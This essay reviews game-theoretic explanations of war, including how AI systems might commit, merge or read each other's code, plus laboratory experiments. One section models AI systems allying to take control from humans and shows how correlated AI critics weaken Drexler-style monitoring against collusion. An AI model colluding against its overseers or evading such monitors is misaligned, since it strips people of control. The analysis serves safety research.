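In Powell's version, the small fall to 0.66 never causes a war, however patient both sides are. With the larger fall to 0.56, greater patience still turns peace into war. In general, war is certain in Powell's version when the rise in what one side could secure by fighting, after discounting, exceeds what a war would waste. In the example with a fall to 0.3, the rise is worth 2.97 and a war would waste 1, so war is certain.

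Both versions make the strong assumptions that the two sides foresee the shift and know its exact size, and that the winner of a war faces no later challenge. They also assume that neither side can make a binding promise, whether through a court or, as some theorists suggest for software agents, by letting the other inspect its program. Finally, they assume that the rising side can pay only from the current flow. If it had savings worth 2.87, it could hand them over at once to cover the gap between 3.43 and 6.3. It would still keep 3.7, more than the 2.7 it gets from war.

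The model also treats each side as a single actor, which Powell showed can hide a further commitment problem. Suppose a country would win a war with probability 0.7, and the war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake. The country as a whole should accept any deal that gives it at least 63 per cent of the stakes, and its opponent should be willing to concede up to 73 per cent. But whichever faction governs the country keeps 80 per cent of the country's share. Peace gives the current governing faction an even chance of staying in power, while victory gives it a 90 per cent chance. It will therefore refuse any deal that gives the country less than about 93 per cent of the stakes, which is more than the opponent will concede. The faction's domestic rivals would gain from peace, but they can't commit to compensating it once they are in office.

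The cost of keeping the peace can also give states a reason to fight. Most models of war leave out the cost of the armed forces that deterrence requires. Powell found that if two very patient states together spend 12 per cent of their resources guarding against each other, and a war would destroy only 10 per cent, at least one of them prefers to attack. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to Dulles that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose. The United States didn't start one, but his letter shows that a leader can believe deterrence will work and still doubt that it is worth the expense.

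Experimenters impose power shifts on volunteers, so their results don't show how often power shifts fast enough to matter outside the lab. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts as "exceedingly rare". Most growth is more like the ten small steps than the single large one. New weapons or the loss of an ally can change the odds faster. The theory therefore gives stronger reason to expect trouble from sudden breakthroughs than from one member steadily outgrowing the others.

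### Bargaining over power itself

If the rising side's future strength is the problem, it could offer to give up some of that strength. Fearon mentioned this possibility, and Chadefaux (2011) modeled it in *Bargaining over power*. Two states bargain over both territory and the military resources that decide who would win a war. If they can freely transfer or give up those resources, they never fight, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

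In the example above, the rising side could limit its growth so that its partner's odds fall only to 0.66 in the next period. By avoiding war, it would get 3.7 instead of 2.7, and it could still rise to its full strength in ten steps. But its partner must be able to see that it is keeping to the slower pace, and the rising side must be unable to speed up suddenly. Battleships suit such a deal because they are hard to hide and take years to replace.

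Chadefaux's cases show that states bargain in this way. After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States was building one to surpass it and Japan was expanding its own. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and required the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 the European Coal and Steel Community placed French and German production of both materials, which were essential for war, under a common authority. This let Germany's economy grow while making it harder for Germany to rearm unnoticed.

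An earlier bargain kept the peace among three powers but harmed an outsider. Russian victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria. Its foreign minister, Kaunitz, declared that Austria could not stand by while the balance of power was destroyed. Russia, Prussia and Austria settled the matter in 1772 by each taking part of Poland, which achieved both internal peace and joint action among the three.

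These cases show that such bargains are possible, but not how often they succeed. Chadefaux suspected that most of them leave no record, because a state that expects its growth to provoke a war may simply hold back. If so, large power shifts are rare partly because states avoid the ones they expect to lead to war, and their rarity doesn't show that the avoided shifts would have been harmless. The 1922 treaty also didn't last, and Japan and the United States were at war within twenty years.

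Chadefaux identified several conditions under which the solution fails. Members can't hand over morale, skill or knowledge, although he thought these mattered mainly in combination with weapons and territory, which they can hand over. The solution can also fail because some capabilities come only in large units. A state with one nuclear weapon can't give up a third of it, so it may have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that the state becomes the vulnerable side.

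The solution can also fail when wealth itself is the source of power. The rising side must then give up immediate benefits to reassure the declining side about the future. An impatient rising side may refuse, and a patient declining side may then prefer to fight. Greater patience in the rising side can help by making the sacrifice easier to accept. Chadefaux suggested that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy might be the most dangerous pairing, but noted that researchers can't observe how much leaders value the future.

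Domestic politics can also block a bargain. After Japan signed another naval agreement in 1930, an attacker tried to assassinate Prime Minister Hamaguchi, and many in the army and on the political right regarded the agreement as treason. Even a leader who survives such opposition can't guarantee that a successor will honor the agreement.

In a group of more than two states, one that disarms to reassure a neighbour also becomes weaker against all the others. In Chadefaux's three-state example, the state in the middle may rationally fight a declining neighbour, because the concessions needed to satisfy it would put the middle state at too great a disadvantage against the third. The example leaves out alliances, so it doesn't show what happens when states can combine against one another.

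### Coalitions whose members can remove one another

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models a group in which any set of members with more than half of the total strength can remove the rest. Removed members lose their strength permanently, and the survivors share the spoils in proportion to their own. No one can make a binding promise to spare a partner later. All members know how strong the others are and think ahead.

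A member should join a plot to remove another only if it will also survive any plots that follow. Suppose three members have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so a plot needs more than 6, which any two members have together but none has alone. After two members remove the third, however, the stronger of them holds more than half of the remaining strength and removes the weaker. If 3 and 4 remove 5, for example, 4 then removes 3. The weaker member of each pair therefore refuses to join, and all three stay.

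If a fourth member with a strength of 10 joins, the total rises to 22, so the newcomer can't rule alone. The other three have a combined strength of 12, which is enough to remove it, and they already know they are safe together. None of them would do better by siding with the newcomer. Even if the members with strengths 4 and 5 both sided with it, the newcomer would hold 10 of the remaining 19 and could then remove them. So the three weaker members combine and remove the strongest.

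More strength can therefore make a member less safe. If the newcomer had a strength of 13, it would hold more than half of the total and rule alone. If it had a strength of only 2, it would survive. The members with strengths 2, 3 and 4 would together hold 9 of the total 14, and they would be safe with one another because none of them outweighs the other two combined. They would remove the member with strength 5, since each gets a larger share when fewer members divide the spoils. A newcomer with a strength of 10 would gain by giving up most of its strength before joining, provided the others could be sure it wouldn't get that strength back.

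This kind of internal peace is fragile, because a stable group can become unstable by gaining or losing a single member. If 3 dies, nothing protects 4 from 5. When members are almost equally strong, a group of three is stable, but a group of four is not, because any three of them can safely remove the fourth. Groups of five and six are unstable for the same reason. A group of seven is stable, because three members are no longer a majority and any majority of four, five or six would itself break up. The next stable size is 15.

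Stricter rules for removing members can make a group less stable. Suppose that removal requires more than two thirds of the group's strength instead of half. In the group of 3, 4 and 5, members then need a combined strength of more than 8 to remove someone. Members 4 and 5 have 9, and once they are alone, 5 isn't strong enough to remove 4. The rule meant to protect everyone makes it safe for 4 and 5 to work together, so they remove 3.

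These results assume that the stronger side always wins and that everyone can see how strong it is. In Milan Svolik's model of dictatorship, however, allies can't fully observe what the ruler is doing. Uncertainty about who would win makes plots more tempting, as in the Polborns' model. Suppose each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the total strength in that fight. If members 3 and 4 attack member 5, they win with probability 7/12, and 3 then beats 4 with probability 3/7, so 3 has a one in four chance of taking everything. Its present share is also a quarter, so on average it neither gains nor loses by joining. Any losses from fighting would give it a reason to stay loyal, but an advantage from surprise could be enough to make it join the plot.

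## Whether more capable agents would escape these obstacles

In the bargaining models, rivals fight because they can't bind themselves to a deal or can't check what the other side tells them. Advanced AI systems might be better at making binding commitments and checking claims, since one program can read another's code and anyone with a copy of a program can test it. If so, many coordination failures come from the limits of human minds and institutions, and more capable agents would avoid them.

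### Merging into a single agent

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AI systems with companies. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each hides information. Merging avoids these problems, but the merged company must keep its managers and staff working for the owners. Dai suggested that two AI systems could merge without that drawback by building a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then giving it all their information and property. They would have to check the new system only while building it, which Dai thought much easier than finding out what code an existing system is running. Merging would end the commitment problem, because the original systems would have nothing left to fight with. Dai thought a whole society of AI systems might combine in this way.

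The parties would still have to bargain over the weights, and maximizing a weighted average can leave one party's goal with no resources. Suppose A and B pool 100 units of resources, and each unit produces either 1.0 of what A values or 1.1 of what B values. With equal weights, the successor would spend all 100 units on B's goal, because each unit produces more value there. A would refuse to merge on those terms, or insist on reserving some of the resources for its own goal.

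In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that merged systems would have no use for the law that the economist Robin Hanson had hoped would keep the peace among robots and also protect human property. Dai also argued that a system that lets people shut it down or alter it could hardly merge with one that doesn't, so this safety feature might put it at a competitive disadvantage.

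### Programs that read each other

Systems that stay separate need to be able to trust each other's promises. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that conditional commitments can overcome the Prisoner's Dilemma but unconditional ones can't. If A binds itself to cooperate whatever happens, B gets a payoff of 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If A binds itself to cooperate only with a partner that has made the same commitment, B gets 3 by making that commitment too and at most 2 by refusing.

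In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed how computer programs could make such commitments. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In Tennenholtz's simplest example, a program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else, so renaming a single variable in one of two copies would end their cooperation.

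Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analysed a less fragile program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It works in three steps:

1. It reads the opponent's code.
2. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for one showing that the opponent will cooperate with it.
3. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects if it doesn't.

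Nobody can exploit this program as long as its proof system proves only true statements. But it is hard to see how two copies could cooperate, since each must first prove that the other will.

Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the copies do cooperate if the search limit is high enough. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a proof system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". The proof system can establish from the code alone that if a short enough proof of this statement exists, the program will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the proof exists, so both copies find it and cooperate. A player who switches to a program that defects gets at most 2 instead of 3, because no proof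 of its cooperation exists.

Small changes in design can reverse the result. Duclaux and colleagues examined a more trusting program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. It always cooperates with DupocBot, which always defects against it. When two copies meet and the search limit is high enough, both defect, because the same logic now makes the expectation of defection self-fulfilling. Two programs that always defect also remain in equilibrium, no matter how much each can see of the other.

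### Conditional commitments in general

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved a much more general result in *A commitment folk theorem*. In one example, two divorcing spouses each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers always fight, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and fight everyone else. If the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, and if both spouses hire one, the lawyers cooperate.

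The theorem covers every two-player game with a finite number of moves. With a rich enough set of commitment devices, the players can reach in equilibrium any average result they could produce together, provided each gets at least what it could secure alone. Neither player has to commit. Each device responds to the other player's device instead of to its move, which avoids circular promises such as two shops each promising to undercut the other by $50, which no pair of prices can satisfy.

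These are the same results the folk theorem allows in repeated games, but here the players meet only once. They don't need patience, and a betrayed player doesn't need to survive to retaliate, because the penalty is part of the same move. Binding promises would also let the rising and declining powers in the earlier example keep to a permanent split.

The theorem also shares the folk theorem's weakness of allowing lopsided deals as well as fair ones. Kalai and colleagues acknowledged that players need a great deal of coordination to settle on one equilibrium. They imagined a buyer and a seller choosing from a huge pile of contracts, where a contract takes effect only if both sign it. Talking beforehand makes them likely to sign the same one, but they still have to agree on terms.

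Binding promises make joint action easier, but they can also destroy a peace that depended on mistrust. Members with strengths 3, 4 and 5 were safe together because none could trust an ally to spare it after a purge. If 3 and 4 can bind themselves to spare each other, they can remove 5 and raise their shares of the spoils from a quarter and a third to three sevenths and four sevenths. Since 5 can make either of them a rival offer, it is unclear which pair will form, but whichever member is left out is no longer safe.

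### Whether AI systems can read each other

These results assume that the players can understand each other's programs. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour is determined by billions of numbers, with no line of code that specifies a goal. Sceptics say that inspecting those numbers is closer to reading a brain scan than a contract. They also doubt that systems whose goals are not explicit could merge those goals any more easily than people could.

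Ordinary code is easier to analyse than opaque network weights, a contrast Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner draw in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). They gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time. This is a clear advance on 2013, when programmers held a tournament for programs that could read each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that analysing code was so fragile in that tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

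Imperfect inspection can still sustain cooperation. Suppose two players each cooperate only if they judge the other to be a conditional cooperator, and each judgement is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the other. With the usual payoffs, they average 3 − *e* each. A player who always defects against such a partner averages 2 + 2*e*, because the partner sometimes mistakes it for a conditional cooperator. Conditional cooperation therefore does better than always defecting as long as *e* is below one third. If a player who cooperates while the other defects gets −5 instead of 1, the limit falls to about 12 per cent. Errors may also be more common with programs written to mislead than with honest ones, so the 88 per cent result doesn't settle whether code reading is accurate enough.

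Those who expect AI systems to coordinate well have several answers to the sceptics:

- Systems without explicit goals could still negotiate and build a successor that embodies a compromise, as Dai's proposal requires.
- Systems that redesign themselves may come to state their goals explicitly, because that would protect them from manipulation and unintended change.
- A successor could contain both networks, let each score the available options and add up the scores.

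Parties that add their scores together would still have to bargain, because the scores have no common unit. If one network's scores are ten times larger than the other's, those scores will dominate the total, so the parties must agree on a scale. Each party could also run a copy of the other to see how it behaves, but AI systems may find it as hard as people do to build a test that a copy can't tell from reality.

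A system may also show its partner one program and run another, a problem that better reading wouldn't solve. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists code that can change after inspection among the difficulties facing program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to its opponent, the outcomes of pure-strategy program equilibria are exactly those of the original game without inspection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect.

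Dai's plan avoids part of the problem, because both parties can watch the successor's construction from the start. They would still have to trust the hardware and confirm that each had handed over everything it owned.

### Similar reasoners and near-copies

Some theorists think that similar agents could cooperate without inspecting each other. Two identical programs with identical information must make the same choice, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma they get 3 each if they cooperate or 2 each if they defect. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, under which an agent should take this kind of logical link into account even if its choice has no causal effect on the other's. By that reasoning the copies should cooperate, whereas under standard game theory each should still defect.

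Even on Yudkowsky and Soares's view, a near-copy of A may not be similar enough for A to cooperate. If the other player matches A's choice with probability *r*, cooperating is worth 3*r* + (1 − *r*) to A and defecting is worth 2*r* + 4(1 − *r*), so A should cooperate only if *r* is above three quarters. If A's payoff for cooperating while the other defects is −5 instead of 1, *r* must be above nine tenths.

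Sceptics point out that near-copies may have different information, instructions and owners. Two copies of a purchasing agent may reason alike and still push for different prices if one works for the buyer and the other for the seller. In one thought experiment, billions of copies of a brilliant scientist's mind work around the world. A sceptic expected most of them to side with their employers rather than with each other. Similar training seems even less likely to keep agents on the same side, since humans also have similar brains and upbringings and often fight.

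Others reply that very capable systems will converge on the same best ways of reasoning, so they will predict each other better than people can predict them. This is plausible, but prediction alone doesn't produce cooperation. In the game of Chicken, a player who predicts that the other will swerve has a reason to hold firm.

### Which causes of conflict would remain

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asked what could lead artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human abilities or better, to fight when doing so leaves them all worse off. Building on Fearon's causes of war, Clifton named three main causes of such conflict between rational agents: private information, inability to commit and miscoordination. A fourth category covers agents whose preferences make conflict less bad for them or even attractive. The table shows what better disclosure and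 commitment could do about each.

| Cause | What better disclosure does | What better commitment does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Lets each side prove its strength or resolve | Protects a side that reveals a weakness | Facts too complex to verify |
| Inability to commit | Lets others check a promise | Makes the promise binding | Threats that are also more believable |
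| Miscoordination | Helps if it comes before the sides commit | Can make it worse | Incompatible demands |
| Conflict-prone preferences | Reveals them | Helps only if a deal both prefer exists | Agents that prefer a fight to any deal |

Clifton warned that making a system's commitments slightly more credible could do harm, because the system may make more threats, and the losses from carrying them out may exceed the gains from better deals.

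Conflict-prone preferences shrink the range of acceptable deals. In Fearon's example, two players could divide $100 or fight at a cost of $20 each, so each would accept any share above $30. If A values each dollar of B's war losses at 50 cents, fighting is worth $40 to A, so A will reject any share below that. Clifton suggested that training could produce this kind of spite if developers reward systems for beating their opponents rather than for their own results.

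### Revealing a secret on conditions

Disclosure is difficult when proof of a country's strength would also reveal how to attack it. Japan faced a similar problem in 1904. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies a similar case, in which a rival doesn't know whether a country's army is weak or strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover the country's weak point.

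Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. The stronger one has a 0.6 probability of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, so it expects 50 from war. It could let the rival's inspectors verify its strength, but if the rival would use what they learned to launch a sneak attack that does damage worth 30, it will keep them out and fight. With conditional disclosure, the stronger country reveals its strength only to a rival already bound to accept an agreed split and not to use the other information. If the rival would also lose 10 by fighting, it expects 30 from war, so a split of 60 for the stronger country and 40 for the rival benefits both. Clifton suggested that AI systems might let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the deal requires.

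DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that with such devices, players can reach any efficient result in equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least what it could expect if the others punished it. The proof assumes that disclosures can't be false, that the devices recognise each other and that all players start with the same beliefs about what the secrets might be. They described these abilities as "inaccessible to current systems" and intended the theorem as an upper limit on cooperation.

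### When both sides bind themselves to 60

Agents that can disclose and commit perfectly can still end up fighting if each commits before it knows what the other has done. Suppose two agents can divide 100. Each can either bind itself to demand 60 and accept nothing less, or stay flexible. Two flexible agents split the 100 equally. A flexible agent that meets a bound one accepts 40. If both bind themselves, their demands add up to 120, so no deal is possible and both get nothing.

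If A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B has bound itself, binding is worth 54 to A on average and staying flexible is worth 49, so A binds itself. If B reasons in the same way, both end up with nothing. Binding is the better choice for each side whenever the chance that the other has done so is below 20 per cent. Each side also benefits from committing first and making sure the other sees it, so both have a reason to hurry.

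More intelligence may not help, because neither agent reasoned badly. Each took a reasonable gamble on what the other would do. Incompatible commitments are therefore the most likely of Clifton's causes to keep producing failures among more capable agents.

Clifton described some partial remedies. Agents can add a fallback to each commitment, so that if their demands clash they go to a second round of bargaining. That helps if they agree on how the second round works, but their fallback rules may clash too. Another remedy, a safe Pareto improvement, replaces the fight with something less harmful while leaving the agents' demands unchanged. This last condition is hard to meet, because agents may bind themselves more often when a clash does less harm. If a clash leaves each agent with 10 instead of nothing, binding itself is worthwhile for an agent as long as the chance that the other has done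 so is below 25 per cent.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that the commitments may prove incompatible when the agents try to carry them out.

### Whether AI systems would ally against people

Some writers on AI safety expect that several very capable systems with different goals would join forces against humans. Suppose full control of the world's resources is worth 100 to each of two systems, while continued human control leaves each with 10. If they take over together and draw lots for control, each can expect 50. If the loser rejects the draw and they fight at a cost of 20 each, each can still expect 30. In this example, both systems gain from acting together against humans even if they fight each other afterwards.

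The conclusion changes if people can credibly promise one system 40 for helping to stop the other. That system then does better by accepting than by joining a takeover that will end in a fight. But 40 isn't enough if the two systems can trust each other to honour the draw. Critics of the alliance argument note that systems with unrelated goals have no special reason to prefer each other to humans. The argument therefore depends on some difference between dealing with AI systems and dealing with people. For example, AI systems might be able to check one another's promises, while people could neither check them nor make equally reliable promises of their own.

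Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives reasons to expect bargains between AI systems and humans to fail. AI capabilities are hard to measure and may grow suddenly, networks are hard to interpret, and the two sides may lack shared conventions for limiting a war, such as sparing civilians or respecting borders. Most of these reasons also apply between AI systems. An AI system can't easily rely on an ally whose network it can't interpret, and an ally that is about to become much stronger is dangerous. Goldstein also argues that AI systems wouldn't need a government or close coordination to wage a civil war against humans. If so, coordination problems among AI systems would protect people less.

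In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that highly capable systems need not collude. Developers can make collusion difficult by using many systems with different training, information and roles, limiting communication between them and having some criticise the others' work. Collusion is fragile if any one system can expose it. His 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, applies this approach to large projects. Competing systems would propose plans, people would choose among them with advice from other systems, and separate systems would carry out and monitor the work.

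The strength of this defence depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose a plot fails if any of 20 critics exposes it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the plot survives 12 per cent of the time. If they are so similar that they all make the same choice, it survives 90 per cent of the time, the same as with a single critic.

Drexler claimed only that developers can build systems that don't collude, which is compatible with the view that systems would collude if left to communicate freely. His critics mostly doubt that developers will pay for the necessary precautions, or that the method works with only two systems. Researchers can test several premises on both sides, including how often different models make the same choice, whether models keep bargains with each other more reliably than with people, and whether adding AI critics from different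 developers exposes more plots.

### What is proved and what is conjecture

The theorems about conditional commitment and disclosure prove that cooperative equilibria exist for players whose devices can recognise each other, but not that players would choose them. Duclaux and colleagues verified their results on proof-searching programs by computer, so the logic is secure, but those programs are short and play a game with known payoffs. Nobody has proved that trained networks can verify one another's goals, that they would agree to merge, or that systems with different goals would unite against people, all of which are predictions about machines that don't yet exist.

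The order in which agents gain abilities may matter more than how far those abilities eventually extend. Clifton pointed out that early AGI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they could inspect their rivals or design more transparent successors. A system that spent time making itself easier to verify could fall behind one that didn't. Even much later, learning how willing a very complex system is to fight might require a simulation that takes a lot of computing power.

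## Laboratory experiments with people

Researchers can test parts of these theories by paying volunteers according to how well they do in a game. The experimenter sets the payoffs and assigns volunteers to conditions at random, so if one condition produces much more conflict than another, the difference between the conditions is probably the cause. Historians can seldom be that confident about causes. Nobody knows how long the leaders of 1914 expected their rivalries to last, but an experimenter can set the chance that a game continues for another round and tell the players what it is.

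### Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas

In the standard design, a computer decides after each round whether the same two players will meet again. The chance of another round serves as the discount factor. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978 and found that cooperation was modestly higher when another round was more likely. First-round cooperation was 19 per cent when the chance was 10.5 per cent, and 36 per cent when it was 89.5 per cent.

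Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, showed that the effect is much larger once players have some practice. They pooled data from 15 papers, almost all published decades after the 1978 study, on 2,415 people who each played at least seven games. The table gives their estimates of first-round cooperation for payoffs like those in the 1978 study.

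| Game | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to how long the game is likely to last. With practice, they learn to defect when it will probably end soon and to cooperate when it probably won't. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) found that people cooperated more in games that ended at random than in games of the same expected length with a known last round.

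A long future does not guarantee cooperation. The folk theorem shows only that patient players can cooperate in equilibrium, and many of the volunteers didn't. In the seventh game, 14 per cent of players began by cooperating when cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, and 49 per cent when it could. Even with a 90 per cent chance of another round, the rate of initial cooperation ranged from 30 to 87 per cent depending on the payoffs.

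Dal Bó and Fréchette traced much of this variation to the risk of cooperating with a partner who defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, A might face a partner, B, who will either always defect or cooperate until someone defects. If the chance of another round is 90 per cent, A does better to cooperate until someone defects as long as it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above about 11 per cent. If the chance of another round is 75 per cent, that threshold is about 33 per cent. If A gets −5 instead of 1 when it cooperates and B defects, the thresholds rise to about 47 and 78 per cent respectively.

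A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between patient players is therefore much like a Stag Hunt. In the pooled data, cooperation was high only where players needed little confidence in their partners.

Chance experiences also mattered. Players whose last partner had cooperated in the first round were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating themselves, usually with a different partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggested that early encounters could greatly change long-run behaviour when players start out close to the confidence they need to cooperate. Two groups with the same payoffs and patience might then end up behaving very differently.

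The volunteers retaliated, as the theory requires. In 15 of the 17 conditions where researchers had identified strategies, most play followed one of three: always defecting, cooperating until the partner defects and then always defecting, or copying the partner's last move. But we can learn little from these games about how long cooperation can last, because they averaged about three rounds and the longest ran to 69.

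### Public goods games

Public goods games put a whole group in a similar dilemma. In an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000, four players each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common project. The project paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. If all four gave everything, each earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gave anything, but a player got back only 0.4 of each token they gave. Contributions fell over the rounds until most players gave little.

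Fehr and Gächter also ran a version in which players could see what the others had given and pay to reduce another player's earnings. Many paid to punish free-riders, even when they wouldn't be grouped with the same people again, and contributions rose. In groups that stayed together, contributions came close to the maximum. So people will sometimes carry out threats that a purely self-interested player would abandon.

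They may also aim those threats at the wrong people, so the power to punish helps a group only if its members agree on what deserves punishment. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported results from 16 cities around the world. In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed more than they had, and there the power to punish did little to raise contributions.

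A random ending seems to help less in these games than in the two-player dilemma. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that in a 2015 experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues, contributions were no higher with a random ending than with a known last round, although they fell less from the first round to the last when the ending was random.

Groups can also exclude free-riders. In a 2005 experiment, Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman let members vote to expel one another, and contributions rose to nearly 100 per cent. But someone who contributes to a common project adds to everyone's earnings, so the others have no material reason to expel that person. In the coalition models described earlier, removing even a loyal partner leaves more for those who remain. The experiment therefore doesn't show that members who divide a fixed prize would be safe from one another.

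### Private information or a commitment problem?

Fearon's two main explanations of war, commitment problems and private information, are hard to separate in the historical record because rivals whose relative power is changing are usually also unsure of each other's strength. Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) separated them in the laboratory. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was about to shift, private information had no significant effect on how often conflict occurred.

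This is direct evidence that people fight because they can't rely on promises about the future, even when neither side is hiding anything. It also supports Powell's doubts about explanations based on private information, although Powell was mainly concerned with wars that go on for years.

The result for private information applies only to players who already face a shift in power. If the shift alone makes most of them fight, private information can't increase fighting by much. It could still cause conflict between rivals whose relative power is stable. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't rule out a small one.

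If Quek's finding holds outside the laboratory, inspections that only reveal each side's strength will do little to help rivals whose relative power is about to change. Inspections would also have to support a further measure, such as a limit on how fast the rising side grows.

### When a longer future leads to more fighting

Theory predicts that patience can make a deal fail when power is shifting. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) tested this by varying the chance that a game would continue.

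In Tingley's experiment, 72 students played in pairs, each with a rising player and a declining player. The declining player's chance of winning a fight was 70 per cent in the first period and 30 per cent after that. In each period, the rising player proposed a split of a prize worth 1, and the declining player accepted it or fought. A fight cost each player 0.2, and the winner took the whole prize in that period and every later one. After each period, the game had a 30 per cent chance of continuing for half the students and a 70 per cent chance for the other half.

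With the short future, fighting immediately is worth 0.8 to the declining player, who should accept a first offer of about 0.73. With the long future, fighting immediately is worth 2.13 to that player. Peace is worth only 1.56 even if the player receives the entire first prize, so no offer can make peace better than fighting.

The students played the series of games twice. In the first series, rejection rates were 54 per cent with the long future and 55 per cent with the short one. In the second, they were 63 and 51 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08 on a one-sided test). The evidence is clearer for generous offers. Declining players in the second series rejected 61 per cent of offers of 0.7 or more when the future was long, and 35 per cent when it was short.

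When the future was short, many of the fights happened because rising players offered too little. They offered an average of 0.56 in the first series and 0.63 in the second, both well below the 0.73 needed in theory to prevent a fight.

Tingley's results offer evidence on whether skill eliminates coordination failures. In the long-future condition, players fought more after practice, as expected if the fights come from the structure of the game rather than from confusion. Tingley also ran the long-future game with students before and after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an offer, but the margin of error ranged from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely.

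A longer future can encourage fighting even when neither side is rising. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) reports an experiment in which pairs drawn from 72 students competed for a prize of 100 in each round, and each had to pay 30 for arms. If both chose peace, they split the prize and kept 20 each after paying for arms. If either chose to fight, the fight destroyed 30 of that round's prize and a coin flip picked the winner. The winner then received the full 100 in every later round without paying for arms, and the loser got nothing.

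| Chance of another round | Expected payoff from peace | Expected payoff from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs that kept the peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

One player could start a fight alone, so pairs were at peace less often than individual players chose it. With a 75 per cent chance of another round, about a third of players chose peace, but both players did so in only one pair in twelve.

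Most of these players had good reason to fight, because with a long future, fighting gave both sides a higher expected payoff than armed peace. Disarmament would have been better still. Two players who split the prize without paying for arms would have expected 200 each in the longest game, but the rules didn't allow that. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when disarmament is impossible, but it doesn't test whether they could have agreed to disarm.

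In *The Costs of Conflict* (2014), Smith and colleagues argued that the result also depends on whether heavier arms make war more destructive. They objected that McBride and Skaperdas had made the damage independent of how heavily the two sides were armed, and argued that cooperation is more likely if the damage increases with arms.

### Promises, conversation and the cost of war

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested several possible remedies on 470 students in China. The game had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player made an offer, and the declining player accepted it or fought for all 20 tokens. In the basic version, fighting cost each side 5 tokens, and the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80 per cent in the first stage to 30 per cent in the second. Fighting in the first stage therefore earned the declining player 11 tokens on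 average, but the rising player could offer at most 10 in that stage. The rising player could announce a plan for the second stage but didn't have to keep to it.

| Condition | Average value of fighting at once | Prediction | Games with a first-stage war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 11 | War | 57% |
| Smaller power shift (70% to 30%) | 9 | Peace | 41% |
| Binding second-stage offer | 11 | Peace | 44% |
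| Two minutes of free conversation | 11 | War | 29% |
| Same partner for all 20 games | 11 | War | 37% |
| Fighting costs 9 each | 7 | Peace | 27% |
| Fighting costs 1 each | 15 | War | 72% |

The theory correctly predicts whether war becomes more or less frequent when the power shift, the cost of war or the ability to make promises changes, but the results don't show the sharp line it draws between certain war and certain peace. War still broke out in 44 per cent of games with binding offers, partly because rising players often promised too little. In 42 per cent of cases they committed themselves to a total below 11 tokens, and 60 per cent of those offers led to war. Binding offers raised the declining players' average earnings from 10.2 to 11.8 tokens but didn't raise those of the rising players.

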